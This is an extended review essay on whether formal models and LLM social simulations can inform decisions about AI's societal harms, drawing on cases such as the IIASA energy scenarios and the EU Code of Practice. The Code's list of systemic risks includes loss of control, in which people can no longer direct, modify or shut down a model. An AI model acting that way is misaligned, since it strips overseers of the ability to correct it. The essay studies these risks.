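*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the layout of a prompt can affect a simulation's results. In its experiment, language models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers gave the model the same persona in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table. With GPT-5.2, the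 layout alone changed the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change made a difference of one percentage point with another model.

A generative simulation is therefore a weaker demonstration of a mechanism than Schelling's model of segregation. Anyone can read Schelling's rule and see why the groups separated. When a language model generates a simulated accountant's decision to stop checking, the reasons lie in billions of parameters, and Törnberg and Uitermark compare the result to an oracle. The researcher can show that one model with one set of prompts produced a harm, but can't list the assumptions that were enough to produce it.

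One possible check on a generative simulation is to give it a problem with a known answer. *SocioVerse2* (2026) proposes running classic agent-based models both with their original rules and with language-model agents. But Törnberg and Uitermark warn of "theory leakage". Language models are trained on social science texts, so agents in a simulated neighbourhood may reproduce the segregation in Schelling's model because the model was in their training data. A match between the two versions would then be little evidence of how people behave.

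Researchers may also trust a simulation for poor reasons. In *Limits to Simulated Growth*, Recht (2026) draws on the historian Kevin Baker, who argues that people found early computer simulations convincing partly because they could change the settings and watch different worlds develop. Recht sees the same attraction in simulated survey respondents, known as "silicon samples". Using them to help build a prediction system is reasonable, because researchers can check the system against real data. But people who question the simulated respondents and get plausible replies may conclude that they can understand human behaviour without talking to humans.

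Detailed transcripts can create the same impression. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used one language model to play five energy experts debating Germany's future, and kept more than 250,000 words of discussion so that anyone could inspect each decision. A reader can check the arguments, but the five experts share one model's blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people.

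### When AI is the subject

Researchers can use records of familiar behaviour to correct their simulations of it. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026), for example, compares its simulated consumers with an official index of consumer confidence. No such index exists for a society in which AI makes most decisions.

Imam's work suggests how much a simulation's predictions could depend on having an estimate to start from, which nobody has for a society full of AI. Imam simulated a planned metro closure and recorded the prediction in advance so that others can score it later. A standard formula for how travellers respond to delay implied that 9.3% of affected riders would change their behaviour. Starting from that estimate, Imam's model predicted 11.8%. Without it, the model predicted 45%, and the length of the delay hardly affected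 the answers.

The simulated people are also produced by the technology whose effects are in question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AI advice makes people's opinions more alike, and that the standard deviation of real people's opinions is 10 without AI and 6 with it, a fall of 40%. If the simulated people start at 7 because the language model has already made them too similar, and also end at 6, the fall is only 14%. The simulation would understate the harm because AI had already influenced the society meant to represent life without it. Theory leakage is a risk here too, since language models may have been trained on warnings about gradual disempowerment and could reproduce what those warnings describe.

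These objections are weaker when the agents stand for AI systems, because researchers can then observe some of the actual systems of concern, at least until developers replace them. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) cites experiments in which groups of language-model agents settled on shared conventions and developed collective biases that the agents did not show individually.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) does something similar for finance by replacing the automated traders in a simulated market with language models. More capable models made mistakes that were more strongly correlated, which could make a market unstable. But the market price also moved closer to the true value as more of them took part, so the simulation doesn't show that AI traders make markets worse overall.

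### A simulated market for AI benchmarks

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with fixed rules to study a structural problem in AI itself. Companies compete on benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. If investors and customers reward high scores, companies may improve what the tests measure and neglect what users need. A common remedy is to keep the test questions secret.

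In the simulation, language models play a regulator, four kinds of funder and the planners at six AI companies. The media and 51 groups of customers follow fixed rules. Each company's product has a level of ability in six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety, and each benchmark weights these areas differently. Over 40 simulated months, companies choose what to improve, and customers choose products partly by their benchmark scores. Dave and colleagues then compare each score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark measures.

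Secret tests narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on three, including tests of clinical and legal reasoning. The gap can widen because a secret test rarely measures exactly the same mix of abilities as the public one. Suppose a product rates 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge. On a medical test weighted 65% on knowledge and 35% on reasoning, the product would score 0.605. If the secret version weights them equally, the score rises to 0.65, although the product is no more useful to doctors.

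Dave and colleagues checked this result in several ways:

- They replaced the language-model planners with fixed rules, and the gap moved in the same direction on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.
- They repeated the simulation, with 10 language-model runs and 50 rule-based runs for each main comparison, and made a few more runs with two other language models.
- They kept the tests secret without changing the weights, and the consistent pattern disappeared.
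- They rescored the final products under both sets of weights, which reproduced the direction of every change. Doing the same with the starting products gave the wrong direction for three benchmarks, so the companies' decisions during the run mattered.

This is much more testing than Larooij and Törnberg found in most earlier work, but nearly all of it checks whether the result follows from the model. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmark weights themselves and had no real market to compare the simulation with. When they measured satisfaction only among customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

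Language models and fixed rules agree on this finding, which makes it more credible but also means that language models were hardly needed to reach it. On another question, about evaluators with conflicts of interest, a small comparison gave opposite results for market concentration depending on whether language models or fixed rules made the plans. Only evidence from real companies could show which result is closer to the truth.

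## When do models serve to justify decisions rather than inform them?

A model can influence policy even if nobody has checked it against the world, because numbers make a decision look objective. Legitimation means using a model to give authority to a decision made on other grounds. One way to detect it is to ask whether any result would have changed the decision. Critics have accused two famous modelling projects of the 1970s, one on energy and one on economic growth, of presenting opinions as computer findings. The accusation is only partly right, but both cases suggest safeguards for models of AI harms.

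### How numbers lend authority

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials rely most on calculation when people distrust their judgement, because it lets them decide without seeming to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues similarly argued in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020) that political rivals often use models to support what they already wanted to do, and that politicians can then avoid responsibility by pointing to the model.

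Calculations can also hide the assumptions behind them. Saltelli and colleagues mention a British transport model that depends on a guess about how many people will travel in each car thirty years from now. Some assumptions are moral. Economists comparing health policies sometimes put a price on preventing a death, and a minister who adopts that price can present a political choice as a technical one.

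Extra detail makes a model's assumptions harder to find. The US Department of Energy assessed a proposed radioactive waste store at Yucca Mountain using a model that contained 286 smaller models, and regulators wanted predictions for a million years. But estimates of how long water would take to seep down to the waste were uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so most of the detail was of little use.

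When modellers leave something out, people debating the policy may overlook it too. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, one team warned that 510,000 people would die in Britain if the government did nothing. Saltelli and colleagues point out that jobs and civil liberties were also at stake, but modellers could not simply quantify them and add them to the model. A government that models AI's effect on wages may likewise give less attention to whether officials still listen to citizens, which is much harder to measure.

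These examples show that models can mislead, but they don't prove that anyone used them to justify decisions rather than inform them. A minister who cites a poor model may sincerely believe it. Motives are hard to establish, so a test of the model itself is useful.

### The energy study that restated its inputs

After oil prices rose sharply in 1973, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna with scientists from East and West, began a study of the world's energy supply. More than 140 scientists worked on it over seven years. *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), their report, set out a high and a low scenario to 2030. One conclusion drawn from them implied that the world would have to build a nuclear power plant every few days for fifty years.

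The scenarios came from three computer models. One estimated how much energy people would need, another found the cheapest way to supply it, and the third calculated how this would affect the economy. A widely reproduced diagram showed results passing from model to model in a loop until they were consistent.

Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to study these models and grew suspicious of them. Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, tested them by trying to reproduce their results without using them. For oil in a region that included Western Europe, Japan and Australia, the test went like this:

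1. The team's inputs divided the region's oil into three classes, which cost about $12, $20 and $26 a barrel. Keepin assumed that producers would use up the cheapest class before starting on the next.
2. Another input set the most oil that producers could extract in each period. Keepin assumed that they always extracted that much.
3. A third input limited imports, and Keepin assumed that imports always reached the limit.
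4. He drew the resulting curves with the help of a hand calculator, then plotted the computer models' results on the same graph.

The computer's results fell almost exactly on his curves. The same was true of gas, coal and uranium, and the low scenario also matched closely in almost every case. The models mostly returned the assumptions the team had put in, some of which the report called "guesstimates". The loop was also incomplete, because the link from the economic model back to energy demand existed only in theory.

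Where the supply model did make a choice, a tiny difference in cost could decide it. In the same region, the inputs put the cost of electricity from fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, at $143 per kilowatt-year. Electricity from conventional reactors cost $136 until the cheap uranium ran out in 2005, and $146 afterwards. The model always selected the cheapest option, so from then on it built breeders as fast as the inputs allowed, although they were only 2% cheaper. If the team had assumed that breeders cost 2.5% more, they would no longer have been the cheapest option.

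The team tested the effect of more expensive electricity by doubling the cost of every kind of power station at once, which left their ranking by cost unchanged. Keepin concluded that the supply projections were opinion rather than credible scientific analysis.

Wolf Hafele, who had led the study, and his colleague Rogner borrowed Keepin's title for their rebuttal, *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Hafele and Rogner, 1984). They said that the models were meant to keep many assumptions consistent and were never meant to forecast. They argued that the hard work had gone into the inputs, such as how much coal Western Europe could mine or import, and that it was easy to reproduce the answer by hand once others had done that work.

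This is a reasonable defence of the models. A household budget adds nothing to the figures entered in it, but it can show that a family plans to spend more than it earns. The same argument is a weaker defence of the conclusions, which the team had called robust. Hafele and Rogner replied that the case for breeders became clear only in light of the rest of the study, including its work on uranium supplies. If so, the scenarios were not the main evidence for breeders.

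Hafele and Rogner also found a mistake in Keepin's work. He had claimed that, in the low scenario, nuclear power would disappear from North America by 2030 if it cost 16% more and the limit on coal mining rose by 7%. But the 7% referred to all the coal mined over fifty years, and Keepin had raised the limit for 2030 by almost 40%. When Hafele and Rogner reran the model with a true 7% increase, some nuclear power remained, though their figures show its output in 2030 falling from 491 to 160 gigawatts. Keepin had overstated how sensitive the model was, but a modest change in cost still removed two thirds of the nuclear power. The published version, Keepin's *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984), kept the finding that several main results had passed through the models unchanged.

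Schrattenholzer (1992), a former member of the team, found in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* that the low scenario had come close to the world's actual energy use up to 1990. It also agreed well with what other analysts were by then projecting for the following decades. But the team's most striking conclusion was about nuclear power, and the scenario's figure for nuclear power in 2020 was at least three times the middle of the other analysts' projections.

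Schrattenholzer also recalls that the designers gave a 50% chance that actual energy use would fall between the two scenarios. That estimate is a forecast, despite the rebuttal's description of the models' purpose.

None of this shows that the team chose nuclear power first and then built models to support it, but the models could have legitimized that choice even if the team never intended them to. A government that mistook the scenarios for the findings of a sophisticated calculation would have given the team's assumptions more authority than they deserved.

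### Forrester's city and *The Limits to Growth*

Jay Forrester, the engineer who founded system dynamics, wanted governments to rely on simulations, partly because he thought their assumptions were more explicit than those in people's heads. As Recht recounts, a 1971 paper by Forrester described a model of a city in which four programmes meant to help poor districts (job creation, training, federal aid and low-cost housing) made them worse. In the model, cheap homes attract more people than the city can employ, so it becomes overcrowded and richer people stay away.

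Recht suggests that the simulation matched Forrester's politics. This could happen without any dishonesty. Suppose a city builds 1,000 cheap homes, and the building work and the residents' spending create 400 jobs. If the homes draw 200 jobseekers from elsewhere, unemployment falls, but if they draw 800, it rises. A modeller who already doubts the value of public housing may find the higher figure more plausible, and the simulation will then seem to confirm that doubt.

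Forrester went on to model the whole world, and predicted disaster by 2071 from overpopulation, pollution and exhausted resources unless governments took drastic action. A team led by Dennis Meadows applied his approach in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold 12 million copies. The economist William Nordhaus objected in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973) that Forrester had not based the relationships in his world model on evidence. Nordhaus also showed that the predictions changed dramatically if the model allowed for technical progress or for substitutes for scarce resources.

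Recht writes that the doom predicted in *The Limits to Growth* "did not play out", and that Forrester was wrong about cities too. This verdict is premature for the world model. The 1972 book predicted that growth would stop within a hundred years, and 2071 is still 45 years away. In its standard scenario, which assumed no major change of course, industrial and food output per person began to fall in the first half of this century.

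Two later studies compared the Meadows team's model with data. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) found that the data fit two scenarios best. In both, industrial and food production stop growing within about a decade of the study, but only one ends in collapse. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), by Nebel and colleagues, adjusted the model's settings to fit the data better. The adjusted model still produced a collapse, though most quantities peaked a few years later and somewhat higher than in the original.

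These studies are evidence against the claim that events have already refuted the model, but they are weak evidence that it is right. The scenarios look much alike while growth continues and separate mainly after 2020, so a model can match fifty years of growth closely and still be wrong about how the growth ends.

### What the EU asks AI companies to model

The European Union now requires developers of the most advanced AI models to assess "systemic risks", which include large-scale risks to society as a whole. In July 2025 the European Commission released a Code of Practice that describes how to comply. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Its part on these risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists four that every company that signs must assess:

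- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter gives examples to consider, including the concentration of power and threats to economic security and democratic processes. Each company then works out which of these its model poses. For every risk on its final list, it has to write scenarios, model the paths that could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. "Modelling" can mean tracing causal paths, much as Chin does, and the estimate can be a single word such as "moderate".

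The Code gives diffuse harms some attention but makes them easy to leave out. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but people could also lose influence through the wide use of ordinary AI. Gradual disempowerment does not fit the definition of loss of control either, because people might be able to shut down any given model and still have little say in how their society runs. A decline in people's judgement also does not count as manipulation if nobody is trying to distort it.

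Uuk and colleagues sorted the systemic risks described in the literature they reviewed into 13 categories, including economic disruption, concentrated power, failures of governance and irreversible social change, none of which is on the Code's compulsory list.

A more basic difficulty is that each company assesses the risk from its own model. Suppose ten companies sell equally good AI to law firms, and together their products leave the country with too few trained lawyers. Each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its product would change almost nothing, since the law firms would switch to another, so the harm would not appear in any of the ten reports. The harm has a structural cause by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, and assessing one model at a time is bound to miss it.

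Critics of legitimation would expect a regulator to favour risks that are easy to measure, and the Code gives them some support. Companies must set measurable thresholds for the four compulsory risks, based on what a model can do, but may use other criteria for other risks if such thresholds don't suit. The drafters may have had better reasons for choosing these four, though. A company can address them through its own safeguards, and a cyberattack or an epidemic could do great damage before anyone had time to respond. The experts who led the drafting also urged the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, so the list could still grow.

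### Can anyone put a probability on AI catastrophe?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should not base decisions on estimates of likelihood like those the Code demands. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past cases and no accepted theory, so their probabilities are personal guesses that look more precise than they are.

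*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a partial answer. It adapts a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, which traces the ways a system could fail and estimates the likelihood and severity of each. Because AI has no long record of failures, the paper asks assessors to choose broad bands instead of exact probabilities, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind every choice.

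Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than a figure such as 7.3%, but they may be too wide to decide by. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of some harm between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the number of people it would affect between 1 million and 10 million. The expected number affected is then between 1,000 and 100,000. That range is enough to rank this harm above one expected to affect ten people, but not to decide on a safeguard that would be worth its cost only if the expected number were above 20,000.

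The written assumptions may therefore be more useful than the estimates, since a critic can dispute them one by one. But Wisakanto and colleagues also combine the estimates into a "report card", and a busy official could quote the card without reading the assumptions. Structural harms are difficult for this method too. Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to follow harms as they spread through society, but assessors need a view of how people and institutions will respond to say how likely those harms are.

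### Who gains when nobody models the harm

A government's refusal to use uncertain models is not neutral. If it won't act until someone has reliably modelled what AI does to public life, AI companies can carry on in the meantime, and other people suffer any harm the delay causes. A drug company, by contrast, cannot sell a new medicine until trials have shown that it is safe enough, so a lack of evidence keeps the medicine off the market. Most AI products face no such test, so a lack of evidence usually favours whoever wants to release them.

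People with little power can use numbers as well. Saltelli and colleagues want modellers to disclose more, but do not want governments to give up on quantification. They mention the French *statactivistes*, who used statistics to challenge other statistics in disputes over how to measure poverty and inequality.

Publishing a model gives opponents something specific to criticize, as with the maps of gradual disempowerment. Keepin could test the IIASA scenarios because the team had documented its inputs in a 570-page volume. Hafele and Rogner could find Keepin's mistake about coal because he had published his calculations.

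But openness worked slowly. Keepin's paper appeared two years after the report, even though he worked at the institute and had seen the models' final printouts. A government acting quickly could have committed to a reactor programme by then. For others to check a model of AI's effects before decisions are made, companies that publish one would need to release its inputs and outputs along with its conclusions.

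### Practical safeguards

Keepin's test is easy enough to use routinely. Before relying on a model, an official can ask someone to work out a rough answer from the inputs alone. If that answer matches the model's output, people should argue about the inputs and stop treating the output as separate evidence.

Saltelli and colleagues also recommend varying everything uncertain at once, including the model's equations and boundaries. When three of them did this for forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold. If the IIASA team had let its post-2005 costs for breeders and conventional reactors each vary by up to 10% in either direction, breeders would have been cheaper only about 60% of the time. Readers would then have known that the rapid spread of breeders depended on a cost advantage that was only slightly more likely than not.

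A sensitivity audit also examines how the modellers framed the problem and whose interests that framing serves. For example, a regulator considering the proposal to blur AI advice would learn from an audit that the case for it depends on an exponent nobody has measured. Auditors should also ask who would lose if the advice got worse.

Rival models can expose assumptions that a team never thinks to vary. Other researchers at IIASA had fitted curves to the rise and fall of earlier energy sources, and the curves suggested that nuclear power's early growth had been faster than anything seen before. Schrattenholzer writes that the institute's scenarios failed to take account of this warning. A regulator studying AI and employment could pay a trade union to build a model alongside the industry's own. The two models will be a better check on each other if they don't share data and methods.

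Readers should know who paid for a model so that they know where to look for bias, but the funding alone doesn't show that the model is biased. The organisations that supported or cooperated with the IIASA study included a nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe and the International Atomic Energy Agency, but also Britain's National Coal Board and the United Nations Environment Programme.

It may matter who decided what a model includes. IIASA's models left out social and political factors, so they could not explicitly represent public opposition slowing the construction of reactors. Anyone who publishes a model of AI and work could state who decided to count jobs and wages but not employees' control over their work.

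Decision-makers can guard against the charge that they are using a model only to justify a decision by announcing in advance which results would change their minds. Suppose a ministry wants AI to handle benefit claims and commissions a simulation. It could promise to drop the plan if the simulated system wrongly refuses more than 2% of claims. A result of 3% would then be hard to ignore. Without such a promise, the ministry could publicise a good result and keep quiet about a bad one.

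## Do imperfect models improve reasoning about such harms?

An official who refuses to use any formal model of AI's effects still has to decide what to do about them, and she will rely on a mental model of what causes what. The main reply to the sceptics is that a written model, even a poor one, is easier to correct than a mental one. Experiments support part of this reply, showing that people judge feedback and accumulation badly without help. There is much less evidence that models lead to better decisions, and agreement between models can be misleading.

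### Stated and unstated models

Forrester (1971), in *Counterintuitive behavior of social systems*, argued that everyone already uses models, because a person's mental image of the world is a model. Doyle and Ford (1997), in *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, quote Forrester's description of such images as fuzzy and incomplete. Nobody has a whole city or government in their head, only selected concepts and relationships. Forrester thought intuition leads people to wrong decisions once many parts of a system interact.

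In *Why Model?*, Epstein (2008) answered critics who asked whether he could validate his models by asking whether they could validate their own, which they had never written down. He listed sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. One is explanation. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, although geologists cannot say when the next one will strike. Another is to guide data collection, and Kallel and El Louadi use the knowledge-collapse model this way. If the model is right, people should share less knowledge in fields where AI is accurate and they work only for the immediate result, but not where licences or reputations reward expertise. An equal fall in every field, or no fall at all, would count against the model.

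In *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict*, Thompson and Derr (2009) rejected the separation of explanation from prediction. Plate tectonics predicts where earthquakes will cluster, a pattern prediction in Hayek's sense. A model that explains an AI harm should likewise imply a pattern that researchers could look for.

The choice is also wider than Forrester and Epstein suggest. An essay can state its assumptions too, as *Gradual Disempowerment* does. An equation adds a way to work out whether the conclusion follows from them. But a head nurse's sense of when her staff trust the software too much may contain tacit knowledge that no equation includes.

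### How people judge feedback and accumulation

John Sterman of MIT tested unaided judgement with a game about beer (*Modeling Managerial Behavior*, 1989). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own, which take weeks to arrive. An unsold case costs $0.50 a week to store, and a case a player owes but cannot supply costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on. Only the retailer sees what customers buy.

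Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players in detail. The average team ran up costs of $2,028 in 36 weeks, whereas a simple ordering rule with the best settings would have cost $204. When stocks ran short, players ordered more, paid too little attention to the beer already on its way, and ordered again before it all arrived. The swings grew larger at each step away from the customer, and many players afterwards blamed erratic customers.

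The comparison favors the rule, because Sterman chose its settings knowing what customers would buy. But Rachel Croson and colleagues later told players that demand would stay constant, and orders still fluctuated (*Order Stability in Supply Chains*, 2014), so uncertainty about demand does not explain the players' trouble.

People also misread much simpler systems. In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (2009), Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman showed university students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. More than nine in ten could say when the most people entered. Fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, and about three in ten when it was emptiest. The store is fullest when the lines for entering and leaving cross, because until then more people enter than leave. Many students chose the minute when the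 most people entered or when the gap between the lines was widest. Simpler displays, familiar settings and incentives did not remove the problem.

The same mistake could hide a harm caused by AI. Suppose a country has 10,000 experienced accountants. Each year 400 retire and 600 trainees qualify. AI then makes trainees less useful to firms, and after the first year the number who qualify falls by 50 each year. The profession keeps growing until it reaches 10,500, and after nine years it is back at 10,000. A ministry that watched only the total would see nothing wrong, although by then the country would be training 200 accountants a year and losing 400.

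### Whether using a model helps

Sterman (2002) concluded in *All Models Are Wrong* that people need formal models and simulations to test their mental models. The experiments behind this conclusion show that people reason badly without a formal model, but they do not quite establish that people need one. They also used systems whose rules the researchers knew exactly, whereas nobody knows the rules by which AI affects trust or skill. An official who faithfully follows a wrong model may do worse than one who improvises without a model.

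Few studies test this directly, and most of those are weak. In *Group Model Building Effectiveness* (2002), Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases in which groups built a model of their own problem. Most reports described positive effects on learning and agreement among participants, but few studies had a comparison group. Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 people who had played climate negotiators and tested their pledges in a computer simulation. Afterwards the players knew more about climate change and felt more motivated to act, but the surveys did not measure whether they made better decisions.

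There is even less evidence for AI. In the exercise Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies that are trying to build very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three facilitators after 43 games. The facilitators recall that companies usually stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally, and that good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate. The facilitators themselves also became much more worried about races. But the designers built the game around a race, so players could be expected to race. The paper leaves an evaluation of what the players learned to later work.

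### When models agree

When modellers cannot test a result against the world, they sometimes check whether different models produce it. Richard Levins, a population biologist, defended this practice in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that no model can be fully general, realistic and precise at once, so every model contains false simplifications. If models with different simplifications produce the same result, it probably does not depend on any one of those simplifications. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." As an example, he used three different models to derive the claim that species evolve broader niches in uncertain environments.

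In a 1993 critique of Levins's paper, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that if every model may be false, their agreement is not necessarily evidence about the world. By contrast, if scientists know that one of the models is true, whatever all of them imply must also be true. Even when models agree, they may do so only because they share an assumption, just as employers who share a hiring algorithm repeat its mistakes.

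Michael Weisberg suggested a more modest use of model comparison in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). It can support the conditional claim that a result tends to follow wherever the models' common core holds. Scientists then have to find out separately where that core holds.

### Three models of reliance on AI

Three papers from 2026 describe how people could lose abilities by relying on AI. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse, good advice discourages the effort that maintains a community's general knowledge. The other two models are about people's own skills.

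Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, gives each person two stocks. Cognitive capital, k, is the ability to reason and check without AI. Cognitive debt, b, is the accumulated work that a person produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. If a is the share of demanding steps that the person hands to AI and x is deliberate practice, then

next k = (1 − δ)k + ℓ(1 − a) + νx

next b = (1 + r)b + d(a) − ρx.

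Capital fades at rate δ and grows through unaided work, ℓ(1 − a), and practice. Debt compounds at rate r, grows as people hand over more steps, and shrinks with practice. The parameters ν and ρ measure how well practice works. Debt does no damage in normal times, but in a crisis, such as an outage or a problem the AI cannot handle, output falls in proportion to debt.

People in the model judge the risk of a crisis by how often they have seen one. If they lower their estimate by a tenth after each quiet period, a perceived risk of 30% falls to about 10% in ten periods. They use more AI, the ratio of debt to capital rises, and the true risk rises with it. Meng calls this a cognitive Minsky moment, after the economist Hyman Minsky, who argued that stability encourages borrowing that eventually causes instability. Meng acknowledges that the gap between perceived and true risk results from this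 mistaken way of learning.

Because Meng published the equations and proofs, readers can find two further weaknesses in the model. First, someone who gave up AI but did no deliberate practice would still see their debt grow, by 10% a period in Meng's simulation, even while unaided work was building their skill. Second, the proof that people use more AI in quiet times accounts for their falling fear and the falling quality of AI, but not for changes in their skill. According to Meng's first proposition, less skilled people use AI less, so a loss of skill would push AI use back down, and reliance might not rise at all.

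Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use one equation for human capability, H, and another for delegation to AI, D, which both run from 0 to 1. (This is not the Park whose team interviewed 1,052 Americans.) The first equation is

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

People learn at a rate that depends on α, their existing skill and the tasks they still do themselves. They forget at a rate that depends on β and how much they delegate. The small number ε allows some relearning even when almost no skill is left. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds H, and when other people delegate.

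Park and colleagues simulated 100 people and found a sharp threshold. Capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but dropped to 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. The threshold's position depends on the version of the model. In the equations without random variation, full autonomy stays stable until K reaches 1, while in the simulation chance pushes some people into dependence at lower values of K.

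The equation for H fits 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries well. But for this test Park and colleagues took delegation from data on internet use, so they did not need their second equation. The threshold depends on both equations, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis.

| | Knowledge collapse | Cognitive debt | Enrichment paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | A community's general knowledge | Unaided ability, relative to debt | Average skill |
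| What maintains it | People's own learning effort | Unaided work and practice | Tasks that people still do themselves |
| Who relies most on AI | Everyone equally | More skilled people | Less skilled people |
| What AI adds to knowledge or skill | Nothing, in the main version | Nothing | Nothing |
| Effect of AI failures | Not included | Losses, then possibly more reliance | More skill |

The three models make opposite assumptions about who relies most on AI, yet all of them can produce a decline. This is the kind of agreement Levins valued, and it suggests that the danger does not depend on who relies most on AI. But all three also assume that AI replaces the activity that keeps people capable and gives them no knowledge or skill in return, so their agreement cannot show whether the decline depends on that assumption. When Acemoglu and colleagues relaxed it by letting AI generate knowledge,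 total collapse no longer occurred.

The shared assumption is true of some uses of AI and false of others. Park and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline. The three models therefore support a conditional claim in Weisberg's sense, that people who use AI in place of practice risk losing ability, but they do not establish how much AI use replaces practice.

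Park and colleagues tested one other common objection, that people will put the time they save into something more valuable. When they added a second skill, people who switched their effort to it ended up slightly more capable overall, but only until AI could perform the second skill too.

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* adds a fourth model with a more independent route to harm, because the AI itself deteriorates. The damage depends on how strong people's incentive to work without AI is and how badly the AI degrades. But the model does not confirm the loss of skill. In Meng's model, worse AI makes people rely on it less, which protects their skill.

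The models also have different implications for policy. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, with K at 0.9, making AI unavailable a quarter of the time raises capability from 0.127 to 0.346. In Meng's model, people under pressure to keep up their output may respond to a failure by using even more AI. Requiring unaided work would help in all three models, but mainly because all three assume that such work maintains ability.

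### Policies that work in many futures

Instead of arguing about which model is right, analysts can use all the plausible ones. Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND called this exploratory modelling in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). When nobody can build a single model reliable enough to stand in for the real system, each run becomes a "what if", and the analyst looks for conclusions that hold across many runs. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes developed the idea into robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), for cases of deep uncertainty. It works roughly like this:

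1. The parties list the policies they could adopt, the things they are unsure of, and what would count as success.
2. A computer runs every policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts look for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies to cope with those conditions, and run them again.
5. The parties choose among the remaining trade-offs.

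Suppose a regulator wants at least 60% of accountants to be able to catch a serious AI error ten years from now. It can require one day a week without AI or a yearly training course. With invented results for three futures, the comparison might look like this:

| Future | One AI-free day a week | Yearly course |
|---|---|---|
| AI teaches people as they use it | 70% | 90% |
| Skill fades slowly | 65% | 75% |
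| Skill fades quickly | 60% | 20% |

The course does better in two futures but fails badly in the third, while the AI-free day meets the target in all three. If the first two futures are equally likely, the course has the better average when the chance of rapid fading is below about 27%. Two experts who put that chance at 5% and 50% would therefore choose different policies if they compared averages. They might still agree that the course is risky and the AI-free day is safe. They could also combine the two policies by starting with the course and switching if annual tests show that skill is fading quickly.

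The method still requires judgement. If the regulator raised its target to 65%, each policy would fail in one future. Counting failures can also introduce probabilities unnoticed, since an analyst who adds twenty versions of a future that suits the course will make the course look robust. The table also omits any future in which firms record AI-free days that never happened. Water planners have used robust decision making for the Colorado River, but they had about a century of flow measurements, and no such record exists for skill or trust.

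### Mistaking the model for the world

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith warned in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) that a slight error in the structure of even a good model can ruin its forecasts. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a small error in the starting point grows. A small change in a model's rule can alter the long-run pattern as well as the path. For example, if a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced by 3.83x(1 − x), it normally ends up cycling through about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, but with 3.82 instead of 3.83 it wanders irregularly.

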